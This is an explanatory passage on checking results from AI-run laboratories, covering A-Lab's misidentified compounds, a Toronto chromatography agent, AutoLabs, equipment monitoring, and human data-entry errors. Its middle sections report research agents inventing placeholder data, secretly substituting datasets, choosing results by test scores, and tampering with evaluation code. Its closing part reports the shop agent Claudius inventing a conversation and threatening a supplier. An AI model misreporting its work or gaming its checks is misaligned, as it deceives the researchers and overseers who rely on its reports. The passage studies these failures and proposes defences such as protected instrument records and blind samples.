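Part of the gap between three and 36 comes from different definitions of success. The corrected paper counts a disordered product as a success if it has the target's crystal structure and overall composition. Leeman and colleagues count such a product as a different material, because ordering can change properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction. The re-analysis could improve poor fits and test more known alternatives, but it used the original X-ray data, so it could not settle whether tin and antimony were ordered.

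By the correction's standard, A-Lab's software was right about at least 90% of the successes it reported. That is respectable for automatic screening, where chemists would recheck the promising samples. But it is poor for claims of discovery, because the errors are probably concentrated among materials that resemble known ones, as many of A-Lab's targets did.

### The wrong substance and the old substance

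The dispute involved identification errors, in which the sample does not contain the reported substance, and novelty errors, in which it does but somebody has made the substance before. CaFe₂P₂O₉ is a clear example of a novelty error. Leeman and colleagues agree that A-Lab made it convincingly, but another group had already reported it.

Better diffraction software can reduce identification errors, but establishing novelty requires searching earlier records, because measuring a sample cannot show whether another laboratory has made the same thing. The A-Lab team chose compounds that the Materials Project marked as theoretical, meaning they were absent from the main database of experimentally determined inorganic crystal structures. The team then removed any whose composition appeared in a large collection of published recipes or in a reference handbook. However, the Materials Project includes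 only ordered structures, so an ordered version of a known disordered material could look new.

According to the correction, the team had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This is a reasonable condition for testing whether software can devise a recipe without having seen one, but readers of the original title would not have understood the word that way. Adam's incomplete database had caused a similar problem.

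If the software mistook a known disordered compound for its ordered counterpart, the structural error also made the compound look new. The correction has not reached every copy of the record. The version in PubMed Central, a public archive of papers, still has a summary line that claims 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. A program that collected findings from such summaries would pick up the old numbers.

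A-Lab's reference patterns came from calculations, but its measurements could still contradict the underlying theory. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. The Materials Project's calculations had ranked LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. Szymanski and colleagues concluded that the calculation was probably wrong, and that with a better value for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer look stable.

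### An agent that reads a mass spectrometer

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that chose which samples to measure and interpreted the results. The researchers, mostly at the University of Toronto, wanted to find the best oxidant for turning p-toluidine into the dye 4,4'-dimethylazobenzene. The agent proposed a plate of 28 wells, with six oxidant systems at four doses each and four controls. Chemists reviewed the plan and prepared the plate by hand.

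The instrument combined liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry. A pump pushes each sample through a packed column, and different compounds emerge at different times. One detector measures how strongly the compounds absorb light at a range of wavelengths. The mass spectrometer ionizes the molecules and separates the ions by their mass-to-charge ratio. The agent could therefore compare several properties of the same product.

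The agent identified the dye partly from an ion with a mass-to-charge ratio of 211, the value expected for a dye molecule with one extra proton. The isotope pattern provided another test. About 1.1% of carbon atoms are the heavier form, carbon-13, so a molecule with 14 carbon atoms, like the dye, should produce a second peak one unit higher and about 15% as tall as the main one. In the wells with the least product, the ratio of the two peaks did not fit 14 carbons. An impurity with more carbon was emerging at the same time as the dye, so the agent reported the amounts of dye in those wells as upper limits.

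The chemists had also added the same amount of another substance, acetanilide, to every well after the reaction. This *internal standard* can correct for differences in dilution, because dilution reduces the dye and acetanilide signals in the same proportion. It can also reveal a failed transfer. Wells B2 and C4 gave no acetanilide peak, so the agent flagged them as possible failures instead of recording that they contained no dye. The other 26 wells gave usable data, though the agent also flagged a poor injection from well F2, which the researchers left out of the light-absorption results.

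The longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. A researcher had approved the campaign and switched on the agent's access beforehand. Over the whole campaign, the laboratory's software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, including one made before the researcher had given the agent access to the instrument. These checks limited what the agent could do with the equipment but could not detect whether it had misread a spectrum.

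Three organic chemists independently reviewed the product assignment and found it consistent with the data. The researchers then made the dye by another method and ran it through the same instrument. It emerged at the same time and gave the same mass spectrum as the product in the wells. They also used the synthesised dye to calibrate the light-absorption signal, and calculated a yield in the best well of about 30% of the theoretical maximum. Most of the other wells contained less dye than the weakest standard on the plate, so the researchers reported relative amounts for the whole screen.

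### Which conclusions the plate supports

Potassium permanganate was the best oxidant on this plate. At its four doses, from lowest to highest, it produced 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% as much dye as the best well. No well with another oxidant exceeded 8.2%. Measuring the remaining p-toluidine would have been misleading, because the two systems that used hypochlorite consumed nearly all of it while making little dye.

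The evidence for the best dose is weaker. The researchers ran each reaction in a single well, without replicates, and estimated the measurement uncertainty at about 13%. The gap between 78% and 100% is roughly one and a half to two times that uncertainty, depending on whether the 13% already includes the uncertainty in the best well. Variation between reactions would add to the uncertainty. The drop to 27% at the third dose is also odd, and may be due to real chemistry or a problem in that well. The instrument maker's software found the same drop in the same measurements, which makes an analysis error unlikely but would not reveal a pipetting mistake. The agent injected the 78% well again, but this repeated only the measurement, not the reaction.

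Liu and colleagues reported that three of the other oxidant systems reached between 6.8% and 8.2%, too close to rank reliably. For their later simulations, they still instructed the agent to rank all six systems.

### Choosing wells from archived data

The physical campaign could not test the agent's ability to choose measurements, because the researcher had told it to measure every well. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the archived data through a simulated instrument, which returned the file for a well only after the agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 5, had selected that well. They ran 23 simulated campaigns, with limits of between one and 28 injections.

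It never found the best well with one or two injections. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it succeeded every time. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it had 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st.

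Random order is easy to beat on a plate with such a regular layout. Suppose a program tests each oxidant once at a random dose and then tries the remaining doses of whichever did best. On this plate, the program would choose permanganate after six injections, because even the weakest permanganate well beat every well with another oxidant. It would reach the best well after 6.9 injections on average, about the same as the agent. Liu and colleagues say that random selection is not a fair comparison with informed strategies, which they leave for future work.

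The agent also put all six oxidant systems in the expected order whenever it had at least 12 injections. Since three of them were too close to rank, and every campaign used the same files, this shows that the agent read the files consistently, but not which of those three oxidants is better. The instructions told the agent to treat a weak internal-standard signal as a failed injection and to retry it once, so it recognised failures in the replays partly by following a rule that people had written.

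### Why the Toronto identification is stronger

A-Lab relied on one diffraction pattern per sample, while the Toronto agent could compare the time a compound took to emerge, its mass, its isotopes and the light it absorbed. Another substance might match one of these properties by chance, but is much less likely to match all four. The signals came from the same injections, so a mistake in preparing a well could affect all of them.

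The synthesised dye gave the Toronto team a direct comparison with the real substance. A-Lab could not have had this for a material that nobody had made, but it could have compared its products with samples of the known materials most likely to be mistaken for them. Leeman and colleagues also recommend measuring the chemical composition of new materials and using neutron diffraction where X-rays cannot distinguish the metals. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, so they can distinguish some metals with similar numbers of electrons.

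The two projects also treated unclear results differently. The Toronto agent left two wells without a value and gave upper limits for others. In 2023, the A-Lab team sorted its results into successes, partial successes and failures, and added an inconclusive category only in the correction. Laboratories could build this category into their software from the start, so that an ambiguous pattern triggers another measurement instead of ending the search.

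The Toronto team had the easier task, because it was looking for one known compound with a known mass. Making a reference sample and asking three chemists to review the evidence is practical for a single dye. A-Lab tested 353 recipes for dozens of different compounds, and checking each product the same way would take far more work. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to do the analysis, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

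## Detecting bad measurements and invented results

The Toronto team asked three chemists to review the identification of a single dye, and outside researchers found the compounds that A-Lab had misidentified. Software can do some of this checking by reviewing a plan before the robots start, monitoring the equipment while they work, and testing the numbers afterwards. These checks only help if the numbers came from a measurement, and agents that write up their own experiments sometimes report numbers that were never measured.

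### Checking the plan

AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), turns a scientist's plain-language request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats and stirs chemicals in trays of vials. Without it, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the steps, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). In AutoLabs, a supervising agent assigns parts of the job to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and write out the procedure. Conventional code does most of the translation into the robot's file format, because fixed rules do this more reliably than a language model.

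Before the translation, AutoLabs can review the procedure in two ways. A *guided* self-check asks a language model narrow questions, such as whether the units are consistent and whether each heating step lasts long enough. An *unguided* self-check gives a model the whole procedure and asks it to correct any mistakes. This check can repeat up to five times, and it stops when the model finds nothing more to fix.

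The PNNL team tested 20 configurations on five experiments, ten times each. Some configurations used one agent and others several. The team also varied the self-check, the calculation tools and the language model, which was GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini, or a mixture of the two. (A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.)

| Experiment | Steps in the expert's version | Most demanding test |
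|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene calibration samples | 6 | Run on the robot |
| Lithium electrolyte solutions | 11 | Run on the robot |
| Imine synthesis, one plate | 17 | Simulation |
| Ester synthesis, two plates | 21 | Simulation |
| Timed ester synthesis, two plates | 15 | Simulation |

The choice of model mattered most. Using o3-mini throughout instead of GPT-4o cut the error in chemical amounts by 75% with one agent and by 83% with several agents. GPT-4o made mistakes such as treating the additive in the electrolyte experiment, which came as a 1% solution, as the pure substance. A 500-microlitre vial that should contain 1% additive needs 5 microlitres of the pure liquid, so an agent with this misunderstanding would tell the robot to add 5 microlitres of the solution. The robot could do this perfectly and still supply only a hundredth of the intended dose.

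Unguided checks reduced the error in amounts by 37% in the weakest configuration and by more than half in the others. However, o3-mini reviewed the procedures even when GPT-4o had written them, and *AutoLabs* acknowledges that the stronger model probably explains much of the gain. If one model both writes and reviews a procedure, it may misread "1% solution" the same way twice. Gihan Panapitiya, who led the work, told R&D World that the check can repeat until the system is confident that no errors remain, but if the writer and reviewer share a misunderstanding, the system could reach that point with the error still in place.

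Human review did not fix every error either. A systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved most of the procedures but overlooked missing stirring rates, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unnecessary delay. Three data scientists and software engineers, who had little knowledge of chemical experiments, got worse results on the easier experiments than AutoLabs did when it was told to use its own judgement. These groups are very small, but a checklist is a good way to catch mistakes like the systems engineer's. It is less useful for steps nobody wrote down. AutoLabs left out cooling the samples after heating about half the time when the request did not mention it, but rarely when it did.

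PNNL reports that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully "in every instance", but the paper *AutoLabs* mentions occasional trouble loading the fifth experiment into the robot's software. Like the schema at Ginkgo, loading and simulation show only that the robot can follow the instructions. The robot physically ran only the two simplest experiments, and finding out whether a vial contains what the scientist wanted requires measuring it.

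### Watching the equipment

To detect an empty bottle or a crooked plate, a system needs readings from the equipment during the run, because a review of the plan cannot reveal these problems. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robotic platform that treats an experiment as a *finite state machine*, a set of stages with conditions for moving from one to the next. In a titration, for example, a chemist measures how much of one solution must be added to another before an indicator changes colour. The addition therefore has to stop when the colour changes, rather than after a fixed volume or time. The platform carried out titrations and weighed solids, and could run for up to eight hours without human intervention.

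CRESt, an MIT platform described in *Nature* in 2025, searches for fuel-cell catalysts and monitors its experiments with cameras. Models that interpret images and text look for reasons results vary, such as a sample that is a millimetre out of shape or an object that a pipette has moved. They then suggest corrections to the researchers.

Such monitoring is hard to set up when every machine has its own software. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which Anthropic began developing with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, is meant to solve this. Each device gets a *driver*, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into the machine's own language. Users can add facts that the code does not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety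 limits apply. An agent can send commands one at a time, or write a script that runs without further reasoning by the agent.

QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used MHS to give an agent control of part of its laser system. The lasers must stay locked to a very precise frequency to interact with atoms. The agent developed a controller that recovers a lost lock 99.3% of the time without human intervention. At that rate, if a laser lost its lock ten times a day, somebody would have to step in about once every two weeks. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts behind this rate. The task suits automation unusually well because the equipment can test directly whether the laser is back at the right frequency.

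Other pilots provide less evidence about fault detection. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras spread across three computers. It ran dose-response experiments, which measure how an effect changes with the amount of a substance. The experiments ran about three times faster than before but were not necessarily more accurate. At the University of Washington, an agent watched the curves from a reaction that copies DNA and stopped it at the right moment.

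In Genentech's pilot, researchers were automating a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample, and some samples foamed. Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until the researchers guided it to the physical cause. Foam can make a pipette draw up air, and bubbles scatter the light that a plate reader measures, so no change to the code would have removed the problem. Worse, suppressing the error message could have let the run finish with too little liquid in some wells.

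The agent could distinguish between the two explanations by running the same script with plain water in place of the protein. If the errors disappeared, the liquid would be the likely cause, and if they persisted, the fault would probably lie in the code or the machine. An agent that controls the equipment can run this test itself, but it first has to consider that foam, or at least the liquid, might be causing the errors.

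### What replicates, controls and calibration reveal

Once the readings are in, the obvious check is to compare *replicates*, repeats of the same measurement under the same stated conditions. If each has a standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation *r*, the variance of the mean of *n* measurements is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{s^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)}{n}$$

With independent errors, *r* is 0 and the formula reduces to the familiar *s*²/*n*. The other term comes from errors that measurements have in common, such as a slightly warm incubator that affects every well on a plate. Suppose that *s* is 10% of the measured value:

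| Replicates | Standard deviation of the mean, r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 3.2% | approaches 7.1% |

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of replicates is worth only two independent ones.

The replicates also look more accurate than they are, because shared errors move all of them in the same direction and so do not show up as scatter. With *s* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, four replicates typically scatter by only about 7.1% around their own mean. A program that treated them as independent would divide this by two and report an uncertainty of about 3.5%, less than half the true figure of 7.9%. GPT-5 could notice when replicates on a Ginkgo plate disagreed, but comparing them could not have revealed an error that affected the whole plate.

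If the shared error comes from the plate, spreading the replicates over two plates, two on each, lowers the uncertainty from 7.9% to 6.1%, and putting each on its own plate lowers it to 5%. The same applies to days, reagent batches and instruments. However, *ChemWorld* (2026) points out that sample supply, instrument access and the time each experiment takes all limit how often a physical laboratory can repeat an experiment under closely matched conditions. A laboratory that can make only four measurements should therefore vary whatever is most likely to cause a shared error.

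A constant bias is even worse, because averaging does not reduce it and it does not affect the scatter of the replicates. Detecting it requires measuring a sample whose value is known from another source.

Controls and calibration samples help detect bad measurements. Suppose software rejects any plate whose control falls more than three standard deviations from its usual value. If the errors follow a bell curve, the software will reject about one good plate in 370. If the equipment drifts by one standard deviation and stays there, the software will take 44 plates on average to raise an alarm. Tighter limits would catch the drift sooner but cause more false alarms. Checking for several controls in a row on the same side of the usual value can also catch small shifts faster.

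A calibration curve allows further checks. The samples of known concentration should lie close to the curve, and a reading above the most concentrated one is an extrapolation, perhaps from a detector that has reached its limit. But these samples are often much cleaner than real ones, so the curve can miss interference from other substances. To test for it, a system can add a known amount of the substance being measured to a real sample and measure again. If it adds enough to raise the concentration by 1 gram per litre and the result rises by only 0.8, something in the sample is suppressing the signal, even if the calibration curve looks perfect. A robot can do this test without help, but the test relies on the added solution being labelled correctly.

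### Reports that do not match the experiment

None of these tests can make an invented number valid. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests whether research agents fabricate results under pressure to finish a task. It describes a pattern from earlier analyses of agents' logs, in which agents whose code failed generated artificial placeholder data and reported the results as if the analysis had worked. Programmers often use placeholder data legitimately to test unfinished code, but leaving it in and reporting the output as a finding is harmful.

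*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a 2025 test in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure combines both problems, so it does not measure fabrication alone. The paper also cites a 2026 study that recorded 114 integrity failures, most of which involved agents claiming work they had not done or reporting numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

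Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. The systems had to develop a program that learned a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. The researchers had secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data at random, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would mean that something was wrong.

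The AI Scientist v2 used a reduced or invented dataset in five of its 20 runs, and its papers did not always disclose this. In four of the five, it reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory made undisclosed changes in two of its 20 runs. In one, it used part of the supplied data and scored 71%, slightly above the limit of 70%. In the other, it invented a dataset to speed up the work and scored 66%. That substitution was visible in the logs but could not have been detected from the score, which looked normal.

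Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had looked at the test answers while training its programs, but they found that both used test results to decide which experiments to report. Test results should not influence that choice, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. The researchers gave each system sets of five completed experiments, ranked from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results appeared to have the best test result.

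| System | Chose the best experiment, original scores | Chose it, reversed test scores | Chose the worst, original scores | Chose it, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

("Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation results, which the researchers did not change. Each figure comes from 200 trials.)

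Both systems responded to the reversed scores, but The AI Scientist v2 responded much more strongly. Either system's report could be misleading without containing any invented results. Reports of physical measurements can mislead in the same way. If an agent measures a recipe ten times with a standard deviation of 10% and reports only the highest value, that value will be about 15% too high on average, even though all ten readings are real.

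Agents can also make a different measurement from the one they were asked for. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested AILA, the microscope agent from Delhi, on 100 tasks with three attempts at each. With GPT-4o, AILA failed in 29% of attempts. Most failures came from faulty code, but in 5.7% of all attempts the agent did not follow its instructions. Faulty code often stops with an error message, but a scan with the wrong settings can still produce a plausible image. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, AILA failed in about two-thirds of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on earlier written tests of materials science, but did worse than GPT-4o at the microscope.

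All the models in that study date from 2024, and newer agents may be more reliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The researchers reviewed the agents' code and the record of their exchanges with the model, and found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result. A supervising agent, told to double-check the others' work, caught all five before the final draft. Seven of 11 people had expected the agent to select favourable results, but it mostly dropped attractive claims as the evidence turned against them. Two projects are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a second agent with access to the underlying work can catch false reports.

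Flaws are much easier to detect with access to the logs and code. Luo and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect four kinds of flaw in research by the two systems. Half the projects in the test were flawed, some because the researchers had planted the errors. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the papers, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. With the logs and code, it found 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct, so somebody would still have to investigate each one.

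### Records that the agent cannot edit

Logs are much less useful if the agent writes them itself, since it could put the same false statement in the log and the paper. *Beyond fabrication* cites evidence that agents tamper with the code that evaluates them when they have the chance. A laboratory can reduce this risk by having its instruments write records that the agent can read but not change:

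1. The instrument's computer saves the raw signal with the time, the settings, the device's serial number and its latest calibration.
2. It copies the file to storage where the agent has no permission to edit or delete anything. It also stores a *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents of the file, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered them.
3. The agent gives the file's identifier with every result it reports.
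4. A separate program recalculates the result from the raw file, and the laboratory rejects any result that it cannot reproduce.

Placeholder data would fail at the third step, because no instrument file would exist. Selective reporting would be easier to spot, because the storage would hold all ten measurements of the recipe, not just the highest. This works only if the instrument also records failed and interrupted runs and the checking program looks for results that the agent left out.

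Some evidence from software supports a similar approach. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test called EviBound in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims passed verification. The claims matched the evidence only when the system required proof before accepting them. The test was small, and it is easier to prove that a program ran than that a sample was correct.

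Protected records leave several problems unsolved. A hash or digital signature cannot show that the instrument was working properly. Even if all of A-Lab's diffraction patterns were authentic, its software would still have misidentified some of the compounds. A genuine number can also be attached to the wrong experiment. The recalculation would catch this if the agent cited the wrong file, but not if the file named the wrong sample.

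The agent may also control what goes into the instrument. It could measure a well of pure protein and record it as one of its own mixtures, by mistake or deliberately, and every file would still be authentic. Barcodes and cameras make such substitutions harder, as long as the agent cannot edit their records either.

Another defence is to include blind samples, which look like all the others but have known values that are hidden from the agent. This is a version of the test that Chadwick used on Pettersson's assistants. Suppose an agent invents 5% of its results at random, and every invented value is far enough from the truth to notice. Twenty blind samples would have a 64% chance of exposing at least one invention, and 60 would have a 95% chance. Blind samples would also reveal many honest errors, including biases that replicates miss. But a person, or a system the agent does not control,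 has to prepare the samples and keep their true values secret.

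## When people supply the observations

Blind samples can test people as well as agents, and an AI system that relies on people for its observations has good reason to use them. A person who reads a dial, copies a value from a chart or photographs a shopfront is part of the measuring system and has an error rate like any other part. Some errors are slips of the hand or eye. Others come from habit, unreported failures or lies, and more careful recording won't remove those.

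### How often people copy a number wrongly

Clinical research has the best figures on data errors, because trials have long checked their databases against the original records. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled the error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The papers covered several methods. In *single entry*, one person types the values from a completed form. In *double entry*, two people type them independently and a third settles any disagreement. In *record abstraction*, someone reads a patient's medical records and picks out the values the study needs. In *optical scanning*, software reads the form.

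| Method | Errors per 10,000 values, pooled | Range across studies | Chance of an error in a 50-value form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | 657 | 70–2,784 | 97% |
| Optical scanning | 74 | 2–358 | 31% |
| Single entry | 29 | 4–650 | 14% |
| Double entry | 14 | 4–33 | 7% |

(The last column assumes that errors occur independently at the pooled rate.)

Abstraction produces over 20 times as many errors as single entry, so typing is a minor problem by comparison. The papers gave too little detail for Garza and colleagues to explain the difference, but much of it probably comes from the judgement that abstraction requires. A patient's records may contain three blood pressure readings from one afternoon, and the abstractor has to decide which one to use for the study. Copying results out of journal articles has similar problems. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software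 application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that one person working alone makes errors at a rate of about 30%, counting any small discrepancy, and that experienced people do no better.

Double entry helps less than one might expect. If two typists each made 29 errors per 10,000 values independently, they would both get the same value wrong less than 0.1 times per 10,000. The final error rate would be no higher than that even if they always typed the same wrong number, so that nobody noticed. The pooled rate for double entry is 14 per 10,000. The 29 and the 14 come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests that many of the errors are shared. For example, both typists may read the same badly written 1 as a 7. The person who settles disagreements may also choose the wrong value.

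An average can also hide large differences between sites. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes four study sites that each used double entry for more than a million values. The initial error rate ranged from 0.015% at the best site to 2.12% at the worst. After a supervisor corrected the errors that double entry exposed, the rate at every site was 0%, meaning that the two versions no longer disagreed. Garza and colleagues warn that agreement between records does not measure accuracy and can differ substantially from it.

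Few of the studies behind Garza and colleagues' error rates were controlled comparisons, and different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Teams with high error rates may also have been less likely to publish them. Modern web forms reject many impossible values as somebody types them, so Garza and colleagues expect abstraction straight into such forms to produce fewer errors than the old figures suggest.

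Errors at these rates can change a result even if they are random. Suppose 50% of treated patients recover and 30% of untreated ones do, and abstractors record 6.57% of outcomes the wrong way round. The difference between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 17, and the trial needs about 35% more patients to detect it as reliably.

Any of these studies could miss an invented value. If a nurse writes a made-up blood pressure in the chart and a typist copies it correctly, comparing the database with the chart will find no error.

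### Accurate records of habitual choices

A dataset can also mislead when every entry is true, because people chose which experiments to run. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined crystals that chemists grow by heating metal compounds in water with an *amine*, a nitrogen-containing molecule that shapes the crystal. The main database of crystal structures held 5,010 such crystals, made with 415 amines. Seventy of the amines, or 17%, appeared in 79% of the crystals.

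Jia and colleagues tested whether chemists had good reasons for such preferences. They chose 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare in the database or missing from it. Major suppliers sold all of them, and the popular ones were not significantly cheaper. The team planned ten reactions with each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random from a range around the published recipe, and completed 548 of the 550. At least one good crystal formed with 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and with so few amines tested, the popular ones could still have a modest advantage. But nothing in the results could explain why chemists had used them so much more.

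Laboratory notebooks showed a similar habit. Three students had run 557 earlier reactions over three years, almost always at pH 8, the value in the first published report. The random experiments produced crystals over a wide range of pH.

Jia and colleagues then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones, and tested both on 110 new reactions with amines absent from both training sets. The best model trained on human choices predicted the outcome correctly 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the best model trained on random choices. Since 41 of the 110 reactions succeeded, a program that always predicted failure would have scored 63%. The models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all 23, but 16 of them worked.

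The test somewhat favoured the random data, because the team had also chosen the conditions of the test reactions at random. Human choices may be the better guide under familiar conditions. In a later round, the team used each model to pick reactions that it predicted would succeed and the other did not. For the two amines where both models produced such picks, 16 of the 20 from the human-trained model worked, compared with 12 of 20 from the model trained on random data. For six other amines, only the model trained on random data produced any such picks, and at least one worked for each amine. The human-trained model had predicted failure for these reactions because its data came from people's habitual choices, which left such conditions untried.

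Beker and colleagues (2022) found in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends* that a larger set of published reactions does not solve the problem. They assembled more than 10,000 examples of Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a common way of joining two carbon fragments, and trained models to predict the best conditions. The models could not do this in any meaningful way, even when they had to choose only the solvent and the base. Beker and colleagues suspect that the records reflect chemists' preferences and which reagents were available, and that they lack failed reactions. If 80% of chemists use a certain solvent because it is always at hand, a model that always recommends it will match 80% of published recipes without having learned anything about chemistry.

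Unreported failures also hide how reliable a recipe is. Suppose recipe A works in 80 of 100 attempts and recipe B in 80 of 400, and journals publish only the successes. The literature then contains 80 reports of each, and no analysis of those reports could show that A is four times as reliable. Joshua Schrier, one of Jia's co-authors, told Chemistry World that models need these unreported "dark reactions" to make useful predictions.

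A robotic laboratory can record every failure automatically, but its first experiments will still reflect chemists' habits if they come from the literature, as A-Lab's recipes did. As a remedy, Jia and colleagues suggest listing all the options, removing those that are impossible, dangerous or too expensive, and choosing at random from the rest. This suits a machine, which can choose at random without effort and doesn't have to justify its choices to a supervisor. The method will also waste some material on recipes that a chemist would have rightly rejected at once.

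### What an AI shopkeeper could not confirm

Typists and chemists usually want their data to be right, but an agent that deals with the public also hears from people who want it to believe something false. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which went by Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge at its request.

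Claudius's main tools let it search the web, exchange messages, keep notes and change prices. They did not include a camera, so it knew what was in the fridge only from its records and from what people told it. It also did not know that its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler. Somebody who controls all of an agent's correspondence can keep up such a pretence indefinitely, because every reply the agent might use to check the story comes from them.

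Some of the false information came from Claudius itself. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, and when a real employee pointed out that no one by that name worked there, it threatened to find another restocking service. The employee was right, and a search of the stored messages would have settled the matter if Claudius had trusted them over its own recollection.

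Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Weeks that lost money became rare, but Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on a name for a new "CEO" agent, one staff member claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this and, after further persuasion, announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual CEO.

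Another employee reported seeing several people take items without paying. Claudius offered to pay that employee $10 an hour to act as a security officer, which would have given the shop's only witness to theft a financial interest in there being more of it. Claudius did not ask for a stock count, which could have shown whether more items had left the fridge than the sales records accounted for.

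The CEO agent did not help much with this. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. The agents could at least have looked up that claim, unlike a report of what somebody saw at the fridge.

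Procedures worked better than supervision. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also gave Claudius a tool for creating payment links, so the shop could collect money before placing an order. Claudius could then check whether a payment had arrived instead of having to judge whether a customer's promise was sincere.

Anthropic's staff, and later *Wall Street Journal* reporters, were trying to fool Claudius, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would be lied to in ordinary business. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may be more sceptical. But with the same tools, even they could not have checked whether someone had stolen from the fridge.

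### Hiring somebody to look

An agent that needs to know what is in a fridge, or whether a shop is open, can now advertise for a person to check. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents post tasks directly from software, and lists inspecting a storefront and documenting an event as examples. It claims more than 787,000 profiles, but that number doesn't show how much agents use the site. Soon after the launch, the site showed over 160,000 people offering their services and 81 agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*.

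There is some evidence that agents have hired people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks* relays a WIRED report that an agent helping to run a convention noticed beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. The Semafor article also mentions an advertisement offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile based on the company's own account, lists photographs taken inside shops and a laundromat managed by an AI system, but gives no numbers.

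In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on one day in February. Software had posted 99 of them, though a person could have been directing it. One poster offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the GPS data intact. Another, called GroundAssist, posted seven tasks that asked people to phone an organisation and send structured answers to a web address, where a program could read them.

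Few of these tasks seem to have led to paid work. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places, because some were for hundreds of people. The site's front page gave the same number for "total bounties", so Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job advertisements may also count places. Mehta and Deshkumar report that requesters had filled 0.8% of the places, but another of their figures works out at 2.4%. One of the two researchers completed a small task as a test and never heard back. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

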